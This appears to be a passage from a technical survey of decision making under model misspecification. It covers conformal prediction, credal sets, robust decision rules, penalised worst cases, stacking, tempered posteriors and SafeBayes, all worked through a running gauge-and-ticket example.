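They also show that conformal regions are the smallest regions with the required lower probability under a credal set that the analyst builds from calibration data instead of from a list of likelihoods. Suppose the p-values for a high, middle and low reading are 1, 0.3 and 0.04. (If the largest p-value is below 1, they raise it to 1.) The credal set contains all distributions that give each event at most the largest p-value among its outcomes. These distributions give "middle" at most 0.3, "low" at most 0.04, and "middle or low" at most 0.3, so the lower probability of "high" is 0.7 and that of "high or middle" is 0.96.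 The smallest region with a lower probability of at least 0.95 is therefore "high or middle", which is also the conformal region.

This set also contains information that the size of the region doesn't. If the p-values were 1, 0.9 and 0.04, the 95% region would again be "high or middle", but the second reading would be much more plausible. Chau and colleagues prove that the largest probability gap in the set equals the second-largest p-value, so it is 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. This doesn't help for continuous outcomes, because they prove that under common constructions the spread of the set is the same for every input, even where the regions differ in width.

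An analyst can combine the two approaches. The held-out rule for choosing η is almost a conformal procedure, because it widens every interval until enough held-out outcomes fall inside. With 100 held-out cases and a fine grid, it stops at the 95th smallest standardised error, unless the unadjusted interval is already wide enough. A new case falls within that limit with probability 95/101, or 94.1%. Split conformal prediction uses the 96th, which gives 95.0%. Similarly, an analyst can compute the smallest region of a credal set at many levels and use the held-out cases to choose the level. The likelihoods then determine the region's shape, and the held-out cases determine its width. The resulting coverage is for outcomes, not distributions. Löhr and colleagues left a conformal method for credal sets out of their comparison because its calibration step needs examples with a known distribution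 over the classes, and most data sets record only one outcome for each case.

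## Choosing an action when the fitted models disagree

A prediction region lists outcomes to prepare for, but the inspector often has to choose a single action. With one fitted model, the usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected payoff. When the fitted models give different rankings of the actions, the inspector needs a rule that uses the whole set of models.

### Five rules for one ticket

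A ticket pays 1 if the next gauge reading is high. After three highs and a low, the inspector can buy the ticket at 0.66, sell it at 0.66, or abstain and receive 0.01 for certain. If the probability of a high reading is p, buying gains p − 0.66 on average and selling gains 0.66 − p. The table gives the expected gains under the three fitted models.

| | Law 1 (p = 0.765) | Law 2 (p = 0.618) | Law 3 (p = 0.558) | Worst case | Largest regret |
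|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.105 | −0.042 | −0.102 | −0.102 | 0.204 |
| Sell | −0.105 | 0.042 | 0.102 | −0.105 | 0.209 |
| Abstain | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

Under worst-case expected utility, the inspector finds each action's lowest expected payoff over the set and takes the action for which it is highest, which here is abstaining. Statisticians call this rule Γ-maximin because they usually write the set as Γ.

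The regret of an action under a distribution is how far it falls short of the best action under that distribution. If law 1 is right, buying earns 0.105 and selling loses 0.105, so the regret of selling is 0.209. Under the minimax regret rule, the inspector picks the action whose largest regret across the laws is smallest, which is again abstaining.

The other three rules can permit several actions. E-admissibility permits any action that is best under at least one member of the set. Maximality excludes an action only if some rival has a higher expected payoff under every member. Interval dominance excludes an action only if some rival's lowest expected payoff is above that action's highest. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) credits Γ-maximin to Gilboa and Schmeidler, maximality to Walley and E-admissibility to Levi.

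Interval dominance is the weakest of the three. Suppose a second seller offers the same ticket at 0.67. Buying there is worse by 0.01 than buying at 0.66 under every law, so maximality excludes it. But its expected gain ranges from −0.112 to 0.095, which overlaps the range for buying at 0.66, so interval dominance keeps it. The rule doesn't account for both gains depending on the same unknown p.

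### What the hull changes

Buying is best under the fit from law 1, and selling is best under the fits from laws 2 and 3, so an inspector who applies E-admissibility to the list of three fits has to trade. But abstaining is best whenever p is between 0.65 and 0.67, and the hull contains such distributions, so taking the hull makes abstaining E-admissible. For example, an even mixture of the fits from laws 1 and 3 gives p = 0.661. An inspector who started with prior weights of 0.58 on law 1 and 0.42 on law 3 would hold exactly this opinion after the four readings.

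Using the whole hull instead of only its vertices doesn't change the results of the other rules, because each action's expected payoff, and the difference between two actions' expected payoffs, reach their extremes at vertices. So if one action beats another at every vertex, it beats it throughout the hull. The largest regret also occurs at a vertex, because regret is a maximum of such differences. E-admissibility is different because it requires a single distribution under which an action beats all its rivals, and that distribution may lie between the vertices. With a finite list of actions, the inspector can use linear programming to look for suitable weights on the vertices.

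Now suppose that abstaining loses 0.01 instead of gaining 0.01. Whatever p is, either buying or selling has an expected gain of at least zero, so abstaining is never best and is no longer E-admissible. It is still maximal because no other action beats it under every law. Abstaining does better than buying under law 3 and better than selling under law 1.

| | Abstaining pays 0.01 | Abstaining costs 0.01 |
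|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected utility | Abstain | Abstain |
| Minimax regret | Abstain | Abstain |
| E-admissibility, three fits only | Buy or sell | Buy or sell |
| E-admissibility, hull | Any | Buy or sell |
| Maximality | Any | Any |
| Interval dominance | Any | Any |

In the last column, both cautious rules choose an action that is best under no distribution in the set. The inspector can do better by tossing a fair coin to decide between buying and selling. The coin toss has an expected gain of zero whatever p is, while abstaining loses 0.01 for sure, so abstaining is no longer maximal once the menu includes such randomised actions. In general, by the minimax theorem, E-admissibility and maximality agree on a convex set when the menu includes every randomised action. One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for worst-case expected utility covers this kind of mixing. Hansen and Sargent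 explain in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* that someone who is indifferent between two actions should like a mixture of them with known odds at least as much, because mixing reduces exposure to the unknown.

An inspector who averages the models does not have to make any of these choices. Equal prior weights give p = 0.636, so selling is the best action and gains 0.024 on average. Equal weights assigned after seeing the data give p = 0.647, and the inspector still sells, for an average gain of 0.013. If law 1 is right, selling loses 0.105 on average.

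### The objection that permissive rules allow almost anything

E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance leave the inspector with all three actions when abstaining pays 0.01. This is typical of wide sets, since both buying and selling are permissible at any price inside the interval. The critic adds that these rules use only the ends of the interval. At a price of 0.66, most of the interval favours selling if p is between 0.10 and 0.68, and buying if p is between 0.64 and 0.90. The rules permit all three actions in both cases, so an analyst who collected evidence to locate the interval seems to get no more guidance than someone who knows nothing.

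Defenders of the permissive rules can answer that "most of the interval" carries no information unless the inspector has a reason to spread belief evenly over it. An inspector who has such a reason should use it to narrow the set, for example by bounding the weights on the laws. After 30 highs in 40 readings, the full hull still permits every action. With a minimum prior weight of 0.1 on each law, p is at least 0.684, so buying gains at least 0.024 and all three permissive rules allow only buying. If the inspector has no grounds for narrowing the set, a permissive rule can supply a shortlist, from which the inspector can choose by worst case, by regret or by something outside the model.

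Permissive rules can also lead to a sure loss over a sequence of choices. The inspector may buy a ticket at 0.70, since this has a positive expected gain under law 1, and later sell it at 0.60, since this has a positive expected gain under law 3. Each trade is permissible when compared with doing nothing, but together they lose 0.10 for certain. Judging the two trades as one plan prevents this, because the plan loses under every member of the set and maximality therefore excludes it. The inspector must then remember past trades and let them restrict later ones, which a rule applied separately to each choice does not do.

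### The objection that worst-case rules obey one extreme model

Worst-case expected utility always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on a model nobody finds plausible. Suppose the ticket costs 0.50 and declining it pays nothing. Under all three laws, buying has an expected gain of at least 0.058. The inspector then adds the law with a constant 10% chance of a high reading, although the four readings are strong evidence against it. The worst-case expected gain from buying falls to −0.40, so the inspector declines.

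The worst model also changes with the action. It is law 3 for the buyer and law 1 for the seller, so an inspector who compares the two worst cases uses two different probabilities for the same reading. Robert and Rousseau raise this objection in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*. They are responding to Watson and Holmes, who propose judging each action by its worst case over all distributions close to the posterior. Robert and Rousseau accept that the worst case makes sense for evaluating a given action, but they find it hard to interpret as a way of proposing a new one, and contrary to Bayesian principles.

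This inconsistency can make a cautious inspector miss a certain gain. With the option of doing nothing, the inspector will refuse to buy at 0.60, where the worst case is −0.042, and refuse to sell at 0.70, where the worst case is −0.065. Accepting both offers would have earned 0.10 for certain. As with the permissive rules, the inspector avoids the mistake by evaluating the offers together, if both are known in advance.

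The complaint about two probabilities has a partial answer. When the menu includes randomised actions and the set is convex, the action with the best worst case is also best under at least one member of the set. In the original bet, that member need not be extreme, because abstaining is best for p between 0.65 and 0.67. A cautious inspector therefore behaves like an ordinary Bayesian who thinks the ticket is fairly priced. This defence fails in the example with the 10% law, where declining is justified only by a distribution that gives a high reading a probability of 0.50 or less, and all three plausible laws give it a higher probability.

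Minimax regret is less sensitive to a single bad outcome, but it depends on which actions are available. An inspector who can either buy one ticket at 0.66 or abstain and receive 0.01 will abstain, because the largest regret is 0.112 for buying and 0.095 for abstaining. If the inspector can also buy three tickets, the potential gain under law 1 rises to 0.314. The largest regrets become 0.209 for one ticket, 0.304 for abstaining and 0.316 for three tickets, so the inspector buys one. Adding an option that the inspector doesn't take has reversed the choice between the other two. Worst-case expected utility does not have this problem.

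### Penalised worst cases

The inspector can give distant models less influence rather than letting every model in the set count equally. The economists Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini replaced the set's boundary with a penalty for departing from a baseline distribution. An action's value is then the minimum, over all distributions, of its expected utility plus the penalty. If the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the rule reduces to worst-case expected utility over that set.

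Hansen and Sargent use this form to separate doubt about the prior from doubt about the likelihood. For doubt about the prior, they trust each model but not the weights on the models. If the baseline weights are wₛ, an action's expected utility under model s is Uₛ, and the penalty is ξ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the baseline weights, the value of the action is

−ξ log Σ wₛ exp(−Uₛ/ξ).

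The number ξ sets the penalty for moving the weights away from their baseline values wₛ. The worst-case weights are proportional to wₛ exp(−Uₛ/ξ), so they favour models under which the action does badly. The table applies this to selling the ticket at 0.66, with baseline weights computed from equal prior weights and the four readings.

| ξ | Worst-case weights on laws 1, 2 and 3 | Probability of a high reading | Value of selling |
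|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.27, 0.35, 0.37 | 0.636 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.31, 0.35, 0.34 | 0.643 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.68, 0.20, 0.12 | 0.711 | −0.014 |
| Near 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.765 | −0.105 |

At one end, the inspector averages the models, and at the other, follows the worst one. Selling beats the guaranteed 0.01 as long as ξ is above about 0.26. The penalty also limits the ability of the implausible 10% law to rule out an action. With equal starting weights on all four laws and ξ = 0.1, buying at 0.50 has a value of 0.054, so the inspector buys.

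For doubt about the likelihood, Hansen and Sargent let the distribution of outcomes under each model vary, at a price ξ₁ for each unit of divergence from that model. They replace Uₛ with

Tₛ = −ξ₁ log Eₛ[exp(−u/ξ₁)],

where u is the utility of the outcome and Eₛ is the average under model s. They can then average the Tₛ with the baseline weights, or put them into the first formula in place of the Uₛ, with a separate price ξ₂, to allow for both doubts. A version of this second method limits how far the weights may move instead of charging for it.

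Doubt about the likelihoods affects the decision to sell the ticket much more than doubt about the weights. If the inspector trusts the weights but doubts the likelihoods, the inspector stops selling when the penalty ξ₁ falls below about 8, which is thirty times the penalty at which doubt about the weights alone has the same effect. The ticket's payoff differs by 1 between a high and a low reading, whereas its expected payoff differs by at most 0.21 between laws, so distorting the distribution of a single reading can lower the expected payoff much more than moving weight between the laws. Using one penalty for both doubts would hide this difference, and Hansen and Sargent see little reason to combine them.

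They also argue that doubt about the likelihood cannot be reduced to doubt about a prior. Any prior over an infinite-dimensional family concentrates on a part of it that is small in a topological sense, so an analyst who tries to cover every nearby distribution with such a prior will exclude many of the distributions that caused the worry. In this approach, the analyst lists the likelihoods that can be described and uses the penalty to cover departures that can't be.

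Caution does not always change the action. In one example, a forecaster wants a small squared error and the baseline distribution is normal. The penalised worst-case distribution puts more probability on large errors, but it is still normal with the same conditional mean. The best forecast is therefore the same, although the expected error is larger.

The method does not specify how large the penalties ξ₁ and ξ₂ should be. Hansen and Sargent recommend trying different values, finding the worst-case distribution for each pair, and asking whether it is believable. An inspector who finds weights of 0.68, 0.20 and 0.12 far-fetched after these readings should use a ξ above 0.1.

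A fixed limit on divergence can mislead when there are many observations. Robert and Rousseau consider a nearly normal posterior with variance v/n after n observations. If the divergence is limited to C, the posterior mean can move by at most √(2Cv/n). With v = 1 and C = 0.1, that is 0.045 for 100 observations and 0.0045 for 10,000. The worst case then hardly differs from the original answer, so the decision looks robust even if the model is badly wrong. They warn that this apparent robustness is probably fake.

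### Moving the centre of the set

Worst-case optimisation over all distributions within some distance of an estimate is known as distributionally robust optimisation. Its users want the set to be large enough to contain the true distribution. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, centre such sets on a Bayesian fit. One version contains every distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior predictive distribution is at most ε. The worst-case expected cost over this set is the minimum over γ of

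γε + γ log E[exp(cost/γ)],

where the average is over the predictive distribution. The second term is the penalised worst case for a cost, with γ as the price, so choosing a radius amounts to letting the problem set the price. The formula needs a predictive distribution with thin tails. A normal model with unknown variance has a Student t predictive distribution, and if the cost grows in proportion to the outcome, the average is infinite and so is the worst-case cost at any positive radius. Dellaporta and colleagues therefore also define a set by the average divergence from the model over the posterior, which avoids the problem for many standard models.

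Errors in the fit at the centre of either set can lead to a poor decision. Suppose the inspector centres a set on law 2's prediction of 0.618 when the true chance of a high reading is 0.765. The set needs a radius of 0.049 to include the truth, and it then also includes every probability down to 0.464, which is lower than any of the three laws predicts. For a ticket that costs 0.60, the worst case is an average loss of 0.136, so a cautious inspector declines a bet that in truth gains 0.165 on average. If the centre were at 0.70, a radius of 0.010 would be enough, the set would run from 0.632 to 0.765, and the inspector would buy. Enlarging a set to include the truth also adds probabilities on the other side of the centre, and the rule can then base its choice on those.

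Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2026), in *Decision-Making Under Model Misspecification*, move the centre instead. They do not assume that the model is right, and they find the centre as follows:

1. Give the n observations random weights that sum to one. The weighted data are one guess at the true distribution. The analyst can mix in invented observations to represent prior beliefs.
2. Find the parameter value whose distribution is closest to this guess.
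3. Repeat many times and average the resulting model distributions.

They measure closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. If these functions are bounded, an outlier has a limited effect however far away it is. The final set contains every distribution within ε of the new centre by this measure.

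The preprint of this paper, *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025), compares the true distribution with a wrong one whose mean is too high, in an example with 20% outliers. The average divergence from the ordinary Bayesian fit is 0.42 for the truth and 0.17 for the wrong distribution, so any set large enough to include the truth also includes the wrong distribution. With the new centre and measure, the distances are 0.55 for the truth and 0.65 for the wrong distribution. A well-chosen radius can then include the truth and exclude the other, though the gap is modest.

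Dellaporta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance from the new centre to the true distribution is at most the distance from the true distribution to the closest model, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. A set with at least this radius has a worst-case expected loss at least as high as the true expected loss. But the analyst usually doesn't know how far the closest model is from the truth, and Dellaporta and colleagues find the theoretical radius too conservative in practice and suggest choosing it by cross-validation. If a fraction η of the data is contaminated, the distance from the centre to the clean distribution is at most 4η plus a similar shrinking term. This bound is loose, because with a Gaussian kernel, the usual choice, no two distributions are more than 1.41 apart, and 4η is already 0.8 at η = 0.2.

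Their main test is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. Each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8, so the best order covers demand with probability 8/11, or 73%. A wrong model can be expensive. Suppose demand is equally likely to be near 10 or near 30, each with a standard deviation of 2. Fitting a normal model with the standard deviation fixed at 2 gives a mean of 20 and an order of about 21. The average cost is then about 52, compared with 34 for the best order of about 30.

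Dellaporta and colleagues simulated demand with two peaks and fitted a model with one, using 20 observations and repeating each experiment 100 times. The sets centred on ordinary Bayesian fits needed a very large radius and led to costly, conservative orders. The recentred set did much better, probably because the randomly weighted fits settled on both peaks. With one product, a set centred on the raw data, with no model, had a slightly lower average cost than the recentred set for most small radii, but the recentred set's costs varied less. With five products, the raw-data set's costs were lower on average and varied less.

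In other tests, where 10% or 20% of the training data came from a different distribution, the recentred set had the best trade-off between average cost and its variance. Outliers in a simulated portfolio of five assets did not affect it either, while its rivals did worse at small radii. When the newsvendor data had no contamination, the ordinary Bayesian sets beat both the recentred set and the raw-data set. The recentred set also takes more computation.

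The contaminated tests scored every decision on clean data, which is appropriate if the outliers are recording errors. But if the outliers are real surges in demand, a method that discounts them will leave the seller short of stock in the next surge.

### Credal sets for rare, severe losses

Maximizing expected utility can mean accepting a small chance of disaster, even when the probabilities are known. Löhr and colleagues combine a credal set with a rule based only on severe losses. The rule uses the conditional value-at-risk at level τ, which is the average of the worst fraction τ of losses. An equivalent formula averages the amount by which each loss exceeds a threshold v, counting smaller losses as zero. With v fixed, this average is an ordinary expectation, and they choose the prediction whose highest expectation over the credal set is lowest. They set v using labelled data held back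 from training.

Fixing v also simplifies the search for the worst case, because the conditional value-at-risk itself can be largest between the vertices. Suppose one distribution gives a loss of 10 with probability 0.05 and no loss otherwise, and another always gives a loss of 5. The average of the worst 10% of losses is 5 under each distribution but 6.25 under their even mixture.

The rule makes predictions less confident. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurs, and the threshold v is 0.5. The best prediction for the tail is then 0.61 and 0.39. Giving the likely class a probability of 0.61 already brings its loss down to v, so a higher probability would not help, and the remaining 0.39 reduces the loss if the unlikely class occurs.

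Löhr and colleagues build their set from one trained network rather than from rival likelihoods. For each new case, they find the training examples that the network represents similarly. The set contains the class probabilities that explain those examples nearly as well as the best estimate does, so it widens when there are few similar examples.

In their driving task, a car can take a short route through three hazardous cells or a longer safe one. The short route has the better average reward, but the car crashes on about 27% of drives, or about 10% per cell if the cells are alike. The planner learns from a fixed data set with k observations of each hazardous cell. An agent that maximised the estimated average reward always took the short route. An agent that minimised the estimated tail loss did the same when k was small, because it estimated a crash probability of zero for any cell with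 no recorded crash. The agent with a credal set had a crash rate of 0% for every k. After five observations of a cell without a crash, for example, a relative-likelihood threshold of 0.05 still allows a crash probability of up to 0.45.

The last two agents both minimise tail loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of the set. The safe route has a lower average reward, though, so the result favours the credal agent only for someone who dislikes crashes more than the reward already reflects. On increasingly corrupted images of tissue samples, the full method matched or beat the alternatives at τ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. Its average loss was slightly higher on mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

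### A worst-case learner against Bayesian learners

The AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. A hypothesis can be a set of distributions, and the agent ranks plans by their worst case over that set. The agent also keeps an offset, which records the reward its plan would have received in situations that the data have ruled out.

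The offset prevents the reversal that dilation causes in the example of the gauge with possibly crossed wires. A cautious inspector who conditions in the ordinary way declines the 0.45 bet on a good batch after either reading, although always taking it gains 0.05 on average. With the offset, an inspector who sees a high reading also counts the half of cases in which the reading would have been low. Taking the bet after either reading is still worth 0.05 under both wirings, while declining it after a high reading and taking it after a low one is worth −0.125 if the wiring is right. The inspector therefore takes the bet as planned, but the decision now depends on readings that did not occur.

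Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. In their main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms without knowing which is which. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm sometimes incurs a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability for each. The table shows results for agents that always take the action with the highest value. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over a run.

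| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule protects against a very bad prior but gives up a good deal of reward when the world is mostly safe. The regret figures fit runs of 100 choices in which the trapped arm loses 9.6 per pull on average. In a safe world, the poorer arm loses 0.4 per pull. So if the agent knew which arm was better in a safe world, avoiding that arm would be better on average whenever the probability of a risky world was above 4%. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.1 or 0.5 on the risky world should therefore also be cautious at first. The experiment shows the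 harm done by a prior of 0.01 when the true probability is 0.99, but it provides little evidence about priors chosen with the size of the loss in mind.

In another test, the arms' chances of paying can change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The worst-case rule chooses arm 2 because its average payout is at least 0.4. Minimax regret also chooses arm 2, whose largest regret is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for arm 1. E-admissibility and maximality permit both arms. Aryal and colleagues compare their agent with Bayesian agents that are certain of one corner of the range, but acknowledge that a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. Their agent keeps choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 has paid more for a long time, because its assumptions don't link the next step to earlier ones.

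## When one corrected distribution is enough

A set of distributions leaves the inspector with either a cautious rule or several permitted actions. Some analysts prefer to correct a single distribution and then decide as usual. They can change the weights on the likelihoods, the influence of the data, the penalty for a surprising observation, or the size of the model.

### Averaging and stacking

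Suppose an analyst has fitted K models, and model k has predictive distribution fₖ for the next observation. Bayesian model averaging and stacking both produce a single weighted average, Σ wₖfₖ, which is one point in the predictive credal set. They differ in how they set the weights.

In model averaging, a model's weight is proportional to its prior weight times its marginal likelihood. In stacking, the analyst leaves out each observation in turn, fits every model to the rest, and chooses the weights that maximise

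Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ).

Here y₋ᵢ is the data without observation i, Mₖ is model k, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

This example again uses the good batch that reads high 75% of the time, which is between the frequencies under laws 1 and 2. The table starts with equal prior weights on the laws.

| | 3 highs in 4 | 30 highs in 40 | 3,000 highs in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging: weights on laws 1, 2 and 3 | 0.27, 0.35, 0.37 | 0.45, 0.47, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.00 |
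| Averaging: chance that the next reading is high | 0.636 | 0.736 | 0.701 |
| Stacking: weights on laws 1, 2 and 3 | 0.35, 0.00, 0.65 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
| Stacking: chance that the next reading is high | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

After four readings, averaging and stacking choose almost the same point, with very different weights. After 4,000 readings, their choices are far apart. Averaging now puts nearly all its weight on law 2, whose tiny advantage per reading has grown to a factor of 130 over the whole sample. Its prediction moved away from the true 0.75 between 40 and 4,000 readings. Stacking scores mixtures one reading at a time, so it keeps the even mixture of laws 1 and 2.

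*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a study of Bayesian neural networks, describes a method between the two, pseudo-Bayesian model averaging. It replaces the marginal likelihood with the product of the leave-one-out probabilities. Because this is still a product over the whole sample, the method also gives law 2 a weight of 0.99 for the gauge.

Stacking cannot leave the hull, so if good batches read high 90% of the time, it would still predict 80%. Its weights also reflect only the held-out data. The even mixture of laws 1 and 2 gives a bad batch a 30% chance of a high reading, and readings from good batches cannot test that figure.

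Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, compared the two methods on statistical models written by a language model, which produced 250 candidate programs for each problem from a description of it. The task was to predict a US county's expected annual loss from hurricanes, inland floods or wildfires, with 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. Their version of stacking adds a penalty for moving away from the averaging weights.

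| | Largest averaging weight | Stacking weights | Test score, averaging | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The score is the logarithm of the probability density given to the test outcomes, so higher is better. Averaging concentrated its weight on one model every time, but stacking predicted no better. On the flood data, the two methods' scores match to three decimals, which suggests that the two stacked models make nearly the same predictions. If so, the spread of weight between them would be a poor measure of uncertainty. Bhide and colleagues concede that their experiments do not show whether the weights recover the true uncertainty.

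Stacking can also work when the true model is missing from the list. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) tested this with nine randomly chosen candidates. Predictions varied more than when the list included the true model, but were broadly comparable. The test was mild, because the true model belonged to the same family as the candidates.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

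An analyst who trusts one model but not its precision can temper it. The tempered posterior is

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(y | θ)^η,

where the power η, also called the learning rate, is usually between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the posterior equals the prior.

Tempering can correct a posterior of the wrong width. In the earlier example with an assumed noise variance of 1 and a true variance of 3, setting η = 1/3 widens the interval from ±0.196 to the correct ±0.339. The right power here is V/J, the ratio of the two quantities in the sandwich variance, and the analyst can estimate both from the data. With several parameters, a single power generally cannot correct every variance, because each may be wrong by a different factor.

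Tempering does not change which parameter value the data favour. For the drifted gauge, η = 0.4 reduces law 2's odds on the wrong answer after 100 readings from 348 to 1 to about 10 to 1. After 1,000 readings with the same share of highs, the tempered odds are above 10 billion to 1.

Tempering also does little for predictions. In the example with the wrong variance, it raises the predictive variance from 1.01 to 1.03, far short of the true 3. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that the choice of power has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples, though it can help in small ones. Finding the best power for prediction is therefore an ill-defined problem. This happens because, for any bounded power, the predictive distribution converges to the one at the best-fitting parameter value, as *Bayesian inference for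 the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) explains.

How to choose the power remains open. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) shows that a power tuned from the data can behave differently in large samples than a fixed one. Simulating data from the tempered fit and picking the power whose simulations most resemble the real data fails in the simplest models. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in a normal linear model with known variance, the p-value of this check is the same for every power. With unknown variance and a standard reference prior, the p-value doesn't depend on the data, so neither does the choice of power.

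### A regression in which half the points are exact

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed a more serious failure that tempering does repair. In their main simulation, a fair coin decides whether each observation is easy or hard. An easy point has all its covariates and its outcome exactly zero. A hard point has 50 random covariates and the outcome

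Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise,

where the noise is normal with variance 1/20. The analyst averages linear regressions that use from 0 to 50 covariates. All of them assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere, which is false.

The list of models still includes the right regression function. The model closest to the truth uses the four relevant covariates and has an expected squared error of 1/40, or 0.025. Although the easy points lie exactly on that model's line, ordinary Bayes gave weight to models with more and more irrelevant covariates and understated its own errors. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), the longer first version of the paper, reports that the squared error of ordinary Bayes was about three times the best achievable until there were 100 observations.

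Ordinary Bayes did recover in very large samples, but it needed more data with 100 covariates than with 50. When every point had noise of variance 1/40, so that the model was correct, ordinary Bayes performed excellently and the extra covariates did no harm.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the power by predicting the observations in order:

1. Take a grid of powers. In the main simulation these were 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
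2. For each power, compute the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 observations.
3. Draw a parameter value from that posterior and score its prediction of observation i by −log p(yᵢ | θ). Average this loss over the draws.
4. Add up the losses over all observations and keep the power with the smallest total.

In a version of the simulation with polynomial curves, a flat true line and 100 observations, SafeBayes set the power to about 0.4 and fitted the line well, while ordinary Bayes overfitted. In the main simulation, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach the same error as it did with the correct model, as expected when half the points carry little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

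Choosing the power by marginal likelihood instead left it too close to 1. Leave-one-out cross-validation could set the power if it scored squared error, but did terribly with the logarithmic score. Standard model selection criteria and cross-validation also had severe problems when Grünwald and van Ommen used them to choose the number of covariates.

They describe the design as "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks when the easy points have a little noise of their own. But they also cite work by Rianne de Heide, who found the same overfitting, and the same improvement from SafeBayes, in real data on temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London.

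### Why the convex hull matters

Ordinary Bayes goes wrong here because it predicts with a mixture of models. The best single model has variance 1/40 everywhere, so it gives an easy point a density of only 2.5. In the polynomial version, the overfitted curves all pass close to zero at the easy points and disagree elsewhere, so their mixture is narrow at the easy points and gives them a much higher density. The mixture has the wrong mean at the hard points, but its gain in logarithmic score on the easy half outweighs the loss. It therefore scores better than the best single model, although the models in it are individually poor.

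Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad if some mixture of the models is closer to the truth, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, than any single model is, and benign otherwise. A convex model set already contains every mixture of its members, so any misspecification is benign. A set of normal regressions is not convex, because a mixture of two normal distributions can have two peaks, even though the average of two straight lines is a straight line. Making the set convex would mean including every mixture of normals, which they consider impractical.

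Bad misspecification makes the failure possible but not certain. The drifted gauge is an example of bad misspecification under law 2, because the true frequency of 0.6 is two thirds of 0.7 plus one third of 0.4. The posterior still settles on the closest single value.

Taking the convex hull of the fitted models does not solve the problem. Each vertex comes from applying Bayes' rule within one model. If every model on the list assumes constant noise, every vertex can overfit in the same way, leaving no good regression line in the hull.

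SafeBayes avoids the failure because it scores single draws instead of the mixture. Under law 1, before any reading, the mixture gives a high reading probability 0.5, so its loss is 0.69. A single draw gives it either 0.8 or 0.2, so the average loss is 0.92. The difference, 0.22, is the mixability gap. Van Ommen (2015) proves in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* that, under some conditions, a Bayesian expects the sum of these gaps to grow very slowly, so a large total strongly indicates misspecification. The conditions do not hold in the regression example, and a small total does not show that the model is well specified. For example, with the drifted gauge, the posterior soon settles on a good batch and the gap vanishes.

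The power that SafeBayes selects can be a similar warning. Grünwald and van Ommen say in the supplement to their paper that a value well below 1 means the model cannot be right as it stands. They also acknowledge that the selected power depends on the order of the data even when the order is meaningless, and that the proofs that SafeBayes finds a good power need restrictive conditions.

An analyst who only wants good probabilities for the next outcome can use the mixture on purpose. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) defines a distribution over parameter values by how well the resulting mixture predicts. In large samples, this distribution settles on a single value if the model is right, and generally on the best-predicting mixture if the model is wrong. The main practical difficulty is drawing samples from it. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie,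 Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an approximation that standard sampling algorithms can handle.

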